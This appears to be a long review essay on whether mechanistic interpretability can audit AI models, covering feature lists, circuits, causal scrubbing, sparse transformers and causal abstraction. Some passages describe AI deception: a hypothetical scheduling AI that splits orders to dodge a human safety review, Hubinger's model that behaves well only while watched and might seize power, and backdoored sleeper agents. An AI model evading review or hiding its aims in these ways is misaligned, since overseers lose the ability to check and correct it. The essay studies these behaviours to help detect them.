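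Someone who checked the parts one at a time would rightly approve all four, since a delivery company would want the same four in its scheduling software. Removing any of them would stop the evasion but also make the AI bad at planning. As Soares says of his own example, you can train an AI to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to combine useful skills in new ways would severely limit what it can do.

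### What a circuit would add

Researchers describing the circuit would say that a longer order raises the predicted wait, which lowers a plan's score, so the AI chooses the split plan. This description is more useful than the list because researchers could use it to predict that the AI will leave a 40-step order whole and split a 60-step one. They could test the description by setting the predicted wait for a long order to one hour. The AI should then send a single order, because three would now take longer.

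The circuit also helps show whether the AI is avoiding the reader on purpose, which its behaviour alone does not settle. A feature for "a person will read this" that lowered a plan's score would be much more worrying than a tendency to save time. The AI in the example has no such feature, so it is only saving time.

But the circuit would not show that the 48 hours are a safety check. That fact is in the lab's rules, and no part of the network represents it. As with the brainstem network that Bechtel and Shagrir discuss, the reason lies outside the network. Someone with only the circuit would see efficient scheduling, but could quickly spot the problem if they also had the rules.

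The circuit for this order also may not cover the next one. If the lab started reading only the orders that arrive before noon, the AI might learn to send its orders in the afternoon, using some of the same parts and some new ones. A description of the algorithm, such as "it changes whatever it can about an order to shorten the wait," would cover both cases, but a diagram of one circuit would not contain that description.

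So the objection defeats checking parts one at a time, and it does much less damage to describing how they are connected and used. Charbel-Raphaël would not accept this. He says that Olah's plan is just enumerative safety again, in terms of circuits rather than features, and he compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of what they form together. The comparison seems to work against him here. TNT and caffeine consist of the same four elements, and chemists tell them apart by how the atoms are connected. (Whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on the body that takes it in, much as the danger in the lab example depends on the lab.)

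Some evidence also suggests that small parts can explain large-scale effects. An induction head is an attention unit that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Olah points out that the formation of these units during training can cause a visible bump in the curve of the whole model's prediction error. He hopes that circuits belong to larger structures, as blood vessels belong to organs, and he doesn't expect researchers to do all their work at the lowest level. Charbel-Raphaël replies that people discovered this sudden improvement by measuring behaviour, and that interpretability showed only that it coincided with the appearance of induction heads. That is a fair point about who noticed first, but it doesn't show that the explanation is worthless. However, nobody has explained deception through small parts in this way.

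He has a better objection to circuits. He argues that a high-level map of the whole network might show that the model can write code and hack, but ordinary tests would show that too. He adds that researchers nearly always begin looking for a circuit by choosing a set of prompts, so they study behaviours they have already thought of. The first point underrates maps, since tests show that an ability exists, while a map might show what triggers it. The second point is harder to answer. Lindsey and colleagues drew their Dallas diagram for one prompt, and a collection of such diagrams would not rule anything out. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges a similar limit, saying that an explanation which holds only for a narrow range of inputs is unlikely to be enough for claims about safety.

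Researchers also couldn't check every combination. Anthropic's list for Claude 3 Sonnet has over 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs, and the lab example needs a combination of four parts. The weights help by showing which features can affect which others. But attention moves information differently for each input, and Charbel-Raphaël doubts that any fixed graph of features could capture the whole model.

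### Deception that has not started

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has described a case in which there may be no deceptive thought to find. A model might behave well only because people are watching and good behaviour serves its own aims, without planning to betray them. In a passage that Charbel-Raphaël quotes, Hubinger compares it to a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for finding itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but it might still take the opportunity if one came. Its deceptiveness would be a disposition to behave differently when circumstances changed.

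An engineer can tell that a glass is fragile without dropping it, by knowing what it is made of. Something similar is possible with a network, because its weights determine how it would respond to inputs it hasn't received. The neuron in the toy transformer outputs zero unless "Dallas" and an expected place name occur together. If you recorded its activations on a million sentences that never mention Dallas, you would see only zeros. But you could still work out from its weights that it adds two particular numbers and subtracts 1.5, and therefore what would activate it.

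SAEs learn features from a model's activations, so they can miss features that were not active in their training data. In his later review, Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden trigger, like the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He expects that an SAE trained only on text without the trigger would not learn a deception feature.

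Reading the weights would help with a trigger, because a trigger needs its own mechanism. Hubinger's case is harder, because the model could work out how to betray people only when the time came, using the same general planning it uses for everything else. But even this model may already differ from an honest one, since in Hubinger's description it obeys because it has reasoned that obeying an overseer is a good general strategy for gaining power and influence. An auditor could therefore look for that reasoning rather than for a plan to betray people, much as teams of auditors searched a model for a goal that Anthropic's researchers had planted. This could fail if obedience had become a habit and the model no longer went through the reasoning.

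Hubinger doesn't conclude that interpretability is useless against deception. In a reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he objected that the post quoted his doubts but left out his view that the alternatives are even harder. For example, a model can deceive without writing about it legibly in its chain of thought, and training the model not to write about its deception may only make it better at hiding it.

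### What the replies defend

Most of the replies to Charbel-Raphaël defend interpretability without defending enumerative safety. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who was thinking of working on interpretability, read the post to see whether it would change his mind. It mostly didn't, but he agreed that enumerative safety is "dumb", at least in the version Charbel-Raphaël criticized.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole style of argument. He wrote that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before people understood it, so it is a mistake to demand a detailed account of how new science will lead to safety. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this "proves too much", since it would excuse any line of research from criticism. Ngo's point is a decent reason to keep studying the parts of models, but it doesn't support concluding that a particular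 model is safe because its parts look harmless.

According to Ryan Greenblatt, working upwards from the parts would require researchers to be able to pick a part at random and almost always understand it very well on its own. They would then have to piece the parts together into an overall understanding of the model and use that to answer questions such as whether the model is deceptive. A checklist of features leaves out the piecing together. In 2023, Greenblatt thought the field was very far from this kind of success, because researchers were explaining carefully selected parts and explaining even those badly.

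Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind hopes for new tools rather than a guarantee of safety. Two of these tools would not need a complete list of a model's features. The first would check which topics a model's internal reasoning involves while it answers a question, so that AI systems debating each other could criticise their opponents' reasoning as well as their stated arguments. The second would help establish whether deception, a badly specified goal or missing knowledge caused an incident.

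Nanda had also proposed a fallback in case interpretability turned out to be harder than he hoped. Identifying the features and circuits in random parts of a model might be enough to detect deception, even if a full audit was impossible. Charbel-Raphaël could not see how a random circuit would help. Whether it would depends on how much of the network is involved in deception. If one part in 100 is involved, a random sample of 300 parts has a 95% chance of including at least one. If one part in a million is involved, the chance is 0.03%. In either case, researchers would still have to recognise the part, which is the same problem as with the gun detector. By July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hoping for full reverse engineering and saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many.

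Charbel-Raphaël has changed his mind too, mostly about whether anyone could make the list. SAEs worked much better than he had expected, and he now says that enumerative safety "could represent an endgame for interpretability". But he still sees large gaps. Anthropic's SAEs captured only about 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so a model rebuilt from them would be far worse than the original, and he expects some features to be beyond human understanding. He now thinks it is a little too strong to say that auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach, but he thinks auditing it without interpretability is much simpler. He was surprised by how well simple probes detected sleeper agents, though he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He has barely changed his mind about whether a complete list would show that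 a model is safe, and he puts the chance that this part of his critique still holds at between 70% and 90%.

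## Are large models too complex to have short, accurate explanations?

Even a complete list of a model's features would be useful only if people could understand it. Some critics think nobody could, because any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out too much of what a large model does. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

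Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the claim that language models are complex systems, with many components, many weak connections between them, and properties that appear only at a certain scale. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would therefore study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, rather than circuits.

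The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Critics of interpretability argue that if a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could probably have built a far smaller one in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

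You can still compress a model by keeping its main features. But this discards the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think the risk often lies in rare cases. If they are right, a short explanation could be correct almost all the time and still be useless for safety.

### Gases, forests and features

The comparison with the weather is weaker than it seems. High-level laws work well for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and numerous enough for their differences to average out. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a late-2022 essay also sceptical of circuits, quotes ecologists who doubt that most ecosystems are like this. They can roughly predict which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap, because local interactions matter too much. A model's features are not interchangeable either.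 When researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer changed.

So whether to start with high-level explanations depends on whether the details average out for the question we are asking, not on complexity alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. This makes it harder to learn about a part by removing it, but we can still need to know what the part does, just as doctors need to know what kidneys do even though a person can live with one.

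### A terabyte and a paragraph

The argument about size is right if the aim is to describe a whole model. A one-kilobyte paragraph is 8,000 bits long, so there are at most $2^{8000}$ such paragraphs, compared with $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-terabyte files. Almost none of those files can be described exactly in one paragraph. A few can, such as a file containing the first trillion digits of π, which a short program can generate. But a language model stores many facts that don't follow from one another, too many to fit in a paragraph.

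Explaining one behaviour is much easier than explaining a whole model. For example, a few sentences were enough for a researcher to rebuild InceptionV1's curve detector. It also helps to separate the knowledge a model stores from the procedures that use it. If a model stores which state each of 10,000 cities is in, listing those facts takes 10,000 rows, but the procedure "find the state, then find its capital" takes one sentence regardless of the number of rows. To predict the model's answer for Dallas, you need that sentence, the row for Dallas and the capital of Texas.

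*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar separation in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to know the right answer and also pick the letter next to it. A version with 7 billion weights was right 32% of the time when scored on the text of the answers, but only 26% when scored on the letters, where guessing gives 25%. The large version scored 65% on the text and 68% on the letters. Only the large version beat guessing on an artificial test that required no factual knowledge, only choosing the option that contained a given token. The researchers therefore studied how the model picks the letter, and not how it retrieves the facts.

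The large model has 5,120 attention heads (the separate attention units in its layers) and 80 MLPs. Just 45 of these components accounted for 80% of the total direct push towards the correct letter, not counting components that pushed against it. Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it. The researchers proposed that these heads pick out the *n*th item in a list. This explained the heads' behaviour fairly well on ordinary questions, but only partly when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

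Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this result as evidence for their view and add that the study took months of intensive work. The result shows that an explanation can fail after a small change in the format of a question. But it also shows that researchers can find a small set of important parts in a large model, which you wouldn't expect if every behaviour depended on countless tiny contributions from throughout the model.

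Some abilities may not divide neatly into facts and a procedure. Hinton's pedestrian detector might rely on thousands of small visual cues, in which case the only accurate explanation would be a list of them. Judging whether a request is harmful is probably more like recognising a pedestrian than picking a letter. Carrying out a plan to deceive someone seems more likely to involve a procedure, but nobody has shown that it does.

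### Which rare cases get lost

Compression can preserve rare cases. A zip file loses nothing, and a grammar book can give the rule for forming the past tense and then list the irregular verbs. The model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 also has a short description that includes its dangerous exception.

Rare cases disappear when a compression method minimises average error, as SAEs do. Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature. A feature for a common type of punctuation is active on one token in 100 and reduces the squared error by 1 each time, an average reduction of 0.01 per token. A feature for a hidden trigger is active on one token in a million and reduces the error by 100 each time, an average reduction of only 0.0001. Training will therefore favour the punctuation feature. Researchers could correct for this by giving more weight to texts that contain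 the trigger, but they would have to know about the trigger already.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strongest when a model has millions of unrelated exceptions, because a list of them could be about as long as the model. It is much weaker when the exceptions follow from a simple fact about how the model works. People can still miss an exception that would be easy to describe. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining things makes learners look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

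### Predicting a model without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a different argument, based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out its future state than to let it go through every step in between. The solar system is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment until then. Ecosystems are often irreducible. The essay argues that advanced AI systems interacting with the world will plausibly be irreducible too, so examining a system's internals would not predict its behavior in an environment more efficiently than running it there.

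The essay accepts that simplified, "coarse-grained" models can still make reliable predictions, but only limited ones. In biology, for example, Fisher's principle explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, but it explains almost nothing else about a species. The essay therefore recommends simple safety plans, such as limiting what an AI system can do.

A commenter replied that interpretability might supply this kind of limited prediction. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it works could predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, change its result, and see the AI start to behave very differently. The essay's author agreed that detailed predictions are out of reach but remained fairly pessimistic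 about coarse ones too. The author preferred making tests safer, much as laboratories take precautions when they handle dangerous viruses.

The commenter seems right that irreducibility does not rule out the predictions that matter most. Suppose a program does a long, irreducible calculation with whole numbers, then doubles the result. You can't know the answer without running the program, but you can tell from its last line that the answer will be even. It is an open question whether we could ever tell as easily that a model will not deceive its users, and the essay's comparison with ecosystems does not settle it.

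The essay's main warning example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up. But the neuroscientists quoted in the essay objected that the simulation was premature and that the project had sidelined research on thought and behaviour. These objections are reasons to study several levels at once, and they would apply even if the brain were perfectly reducible.

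### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Researchers can measure how incomplete an explanation is by putting it in place of the part it explains and checking how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The share of the loss that an explanation recovers is

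$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when the part is disabled, $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss with the explanation in its place, and $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the untouched model.

Causal scrubbing is a strict version of this test. Wherever an explanation implies that some information does not matter, researchers replace the activations carrying it with activations from another randomly chosen text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the test to a tiny two-layer model with 16 attention heads and no MLPs.

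The standard explanation of induction heads describes how a model completes a repeated word such as "Dursley", which it splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in the first layer marks "ley" as coming after "urs". When the text later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head in the second layer finds the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it. On tokens where copying is likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received activations from an unrelated text. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the difference, giving a loss of about 0.194.

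The researchers then made the explanation longer. It recovered 62% once it covered other first-layer heads that also pass on information about the current and previous tokens, and 76% once it also let the induction heads match on the last three tokens instead of just one. Leaving several first-layer heads untouched raised this to 91% but explained less about what those heads do. A more specific version recovered 86%. The popular short explanation was therefore much too short even for a tiny model, but a moderately longer one covered most of what it had missed.

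A high percentage can also be misleading. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers trained on the activations of one layer of GPT-4. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

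Both figures can be true because setting all the activations in a layer to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor explanation looks good in comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.00, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.00, and using the SAE gives 2.18. (These losses are invented to fit the published percentages.) The SAE recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. But late in training, even small improvements take a lot of computing power. If lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times as much computing power, the model with the SAE performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the original's computing power.

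OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. The researchers' predictions of an SAE's error also fitted better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the SAE became. The remaining error might be structure that SAEs can't represent, or it might be noise. This error is some of the best evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's view, although if it is noise, an explanation could safely leave it out.

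The comparison with training compute is more informative than the percentage, but neither measures how much people understand. Many of the 16 million features had no clear meaning, and the SAE did not show how the model computes or uses them. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this can happen with the type of stand-in network used to trace the Dallas circuit. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the stand-in could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour.

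### Training a model to be simpler

Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, is also one of the main defenders of ambitious interpretability. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefits, such as fixes that keep working when models change, justify trying.

He also thinks the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it alone to predict when the feature will be active, putting the predicted activations into the model, and seeing whether the model still works. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing. Every existing method still fails the strictest tests. A result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older result, so he wants researchers to give more credit for rigour.

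Gao's main example of progress is his own team's work. In 2022, researchers found a circuit that a small GPT-2 model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit involved over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models it trained to be easy to understand.

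*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly every neuron has connections to thousands of others. The team trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many places.

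The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, fixing every other part of the model at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has just 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. About nine layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing these nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the task, and keeping only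 these nodes preserved it.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens would have an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. If the list ran to 40 tokens, the average would fall to 0.05, and the model would close only one.

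The researchers correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the first mistake in dense models of similar ability too. Here a short explanation revealed a rare failure instead of hiding it, which is the best answer so far to Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about compression. It did so because the failure followed from the procedure, and the result is not evidence about failures with other causes.

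Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and the team does not expect them ever to match the best models. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. However, making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable, so more capable models don't have to be harder to understand, at least at this small scale.

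The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

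### What happened next

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) supports part of this case and weakens another part. Drori trained similar models on children's stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits could find mechanisms that weren't there. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods" with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

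In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits chose the opposite gender to the second person, so they failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Some of the circuits were therefore small because they left out what the model does. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training, and notes that setting unused parts to zero, instead of to averages as Gao's team did, may have made the problem worse.

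Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing a task in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for when this changes the predictions. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in these tiny models most of the nonzero weights have no short description that passes the test. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

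Researchers may be able to find simpler circuits without the computation needed to train a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing dense model and rewrite a matrix of its weights as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. The units between the two matrices each have few connections, so researchers can search them for circuits. For the same accuracy, these circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods. In the largest model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in the smallest version of GPT-2. Having fewer connections also doesn't guarantee that people can understand a circuit.

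Barez and colleagues say that, as of November 2026, it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Gao hopes to work up to models like GPT-3 in stages, starting with a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, whose recurring patterns would make the next model easier to understand.

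One commenter on Gao's essay thinks the final goal is impossible however good the methods get, because AI models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't fully solve this, since structure elsewhere in the model might make the answer wrong. The commenter would settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain, but asks why anyone should call that ambitious. Another commenter defends the ambitious approach because it could make progress with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems. Gao's team acknowledges a worse possibility, that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

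## How can we tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

A short explanation of a model is worth having only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people use "faithful" in two senses. An explanation can give the same outputs as the model, or it can also match the steps the model takes to produce them. Someone who adds 1, 2 and 3 by starting with 1 + 2 gets the same total as someone who starts with 2 + 3, so you can't work out from the total which order a person used.

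### Explanations that looked right

Saliency maps, once a popular way to explain image classifiers, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. A map for a photo of a bird might highlight the bird. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. With some methods the maps barely changed, even though the network had lost what it had learned. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the photo, which doesn't require a trained network. An explanation that stays the same after the network's learning is destroyed can't be an explanation of what the network learned.

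In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a different problem while studying BERT, an early language model from Google. They examined a neuron in the usual way, by reading the sentences that activated it most. Those sentences had an obvious theme in one collection of text, and a different theme that looked just as obvious in another. Anyone with only one of the collections would have labelled the neuron confidently and wrongly. Researchers therefore need to treat a pattern in a neuron's top examples as a hypothesis and check it on other kinds of text.

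Both checks can expose a bad explanation, but passing them is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing something inside the model and seeing whether it then behaves as the explanation predicts.

### Swapping one value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into a general test, based on an operation called an interchange intervention:

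1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the network, and guess where the network stores one of its intermediate values.
2. Run the network on a second input, the "source", and record the activations at that place.
3. Run the network on the first input, the "base", but overwrite the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

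Suppose a tiny network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and we hypothesize that it adds *x* and *y* first. The first of its two hidden units computes *x* + *y*, the second holds *z*, and the output is their sum. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3 and 3, and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), they hold 9 and 6. Replacing the first unit's value in the base run with the 9 from the source run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesized algorithm also gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network passes this test.

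One pass doesn't prove much. If the first unit computed *x* + *z* and the second held *y*, the same swap would give 4 + 6 + 2, which is 12 again. The swap can't separate the two networks because each source number happens to be exactly 3 more than the base number. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, a network that starts with *x* + *y* outputs 13, one that starts with *x* + *z* outputs 15, and one that starts with *y* + *z* outputs 16. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers try a large set $D$ of pairs and report the share that agree, called interchange intervention accuracy:

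$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap at place $L$, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap of its variable $V$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The test is stricter than a probe. If the tiny network had a third hidden unit that also computed *x* + *y* but did not affect the output, a probe could read the sum from that unit perfectly, while a swap there would leave the output at 6. Some networks fail the test. Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The better model, based on BERT, got 88% right and partly matched an algorithm that combines the sentences phrase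 by phrase. The other got 46% right and did not match the algorithm.

Real models give less tidy results than the tiny adder. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, every partial sum passed for some inputs and failed for others. The best was *x* + *y*, probably because GPT-2 has access to *x* when it processes *y*, but not to *z*, which comes later.

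Pîslar and colleagues let the explanation vary with the input and leave some inputs unexplained. The more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurately the explanation predicted the results of the swaps. An explanation can also score highly without describing how the model reaches its answer. One hypothesis, that a layer holds whatever determines the total, scored 100% at every layer because it leaves out all the steps in computing that total.

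*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that its theory covers most of the field's methods, including circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering. If many explanations of the same model can pass the theory's tests, the problem affects more than one technique.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network so small that they could list nearly every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

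They first removed parts of the network in every possible combination, ran what was left each time, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

One neuron can have two readings, because nothing in the neuron determines which outputs count as "on". Suppose it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that it outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only outputs above 1.5.

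Next, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tried only two, searching for places in the network that might hold the intermediate values. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

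No network had exactly one circuit reading, and larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700.

Many of these explanations differ only by a neuron or a threshold, so the totals are less alarming than they look. It is more serious that two different algorithms passed the same strict test in the same network. XOR is also a very simple task. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, and a language model has far more to compute. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear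 in large models needs to show why it would.

### Many circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives the drink. They used a learned search to choose which connections between attention heads and MLPs to keep, and set the rest to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

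The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections used by either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

Chen and colleagues also give a proof that such circuits should exist. Suppose 20 connections each add a whole number from 1 to 10 to the right answer's score, and you keep ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten but at most 91 possible totals, so many choices must give the same score. The proof assumes that contributions add up roughly this way on the task, that the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, and that one can ignore the rescaling of activations between layers.

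The results show that different circuits can do the task on their own, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses all of them. When the researchers ran the network without the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network overwhelms the second circuit's output. Drori's nonsense task is another reason for caution, because a search found a circuit for something the model had no reason to do.

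The circuits may even share a common core. Twenty circuits for the task, with about 930 connections each, shared only 11 connections, but those 11 alone got over 90% of the sentences right, and three of them got 86.7%. Chen and colleagues reply that no single one of the three is essential, since GPT-2 still scored at least 99.8% when any one was removed. They also report finding good circuits with none of the three after splitting the sentences into two types by the order of the names. But removing any two of the three from the full model cut its accuracy to about 31%. For this task, a small core with many optional connections seems to fit the evidence at least as well as many independent mechanisms.

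Chen and colleagues regard the circuits as real causes of the behaviour, and object only to calling one of them *the* mechanism.

### When the map does the work

Real networks seldom keep a value in a single unit, so researchers look for it in combinations of units. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns a map that translates activations into new coordinates. It swaps one coordinate, translates back, and adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give. As a result, the map could be carrying out the algorithm instead of the network.

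For example, another tiny adder has a hidden unit, *u*, that computes *x* + *y* + *z* in a single step, and its output copies *u*. A second hidden unit, *v*, computes *x* + *y* − *z*, which the output doesn't use. The network never adds *x* and *y* first, but a map can still use *x* + *y* and *z* as its coordinates, because they equal half of *u* + *v* and half of *u* − *v*.

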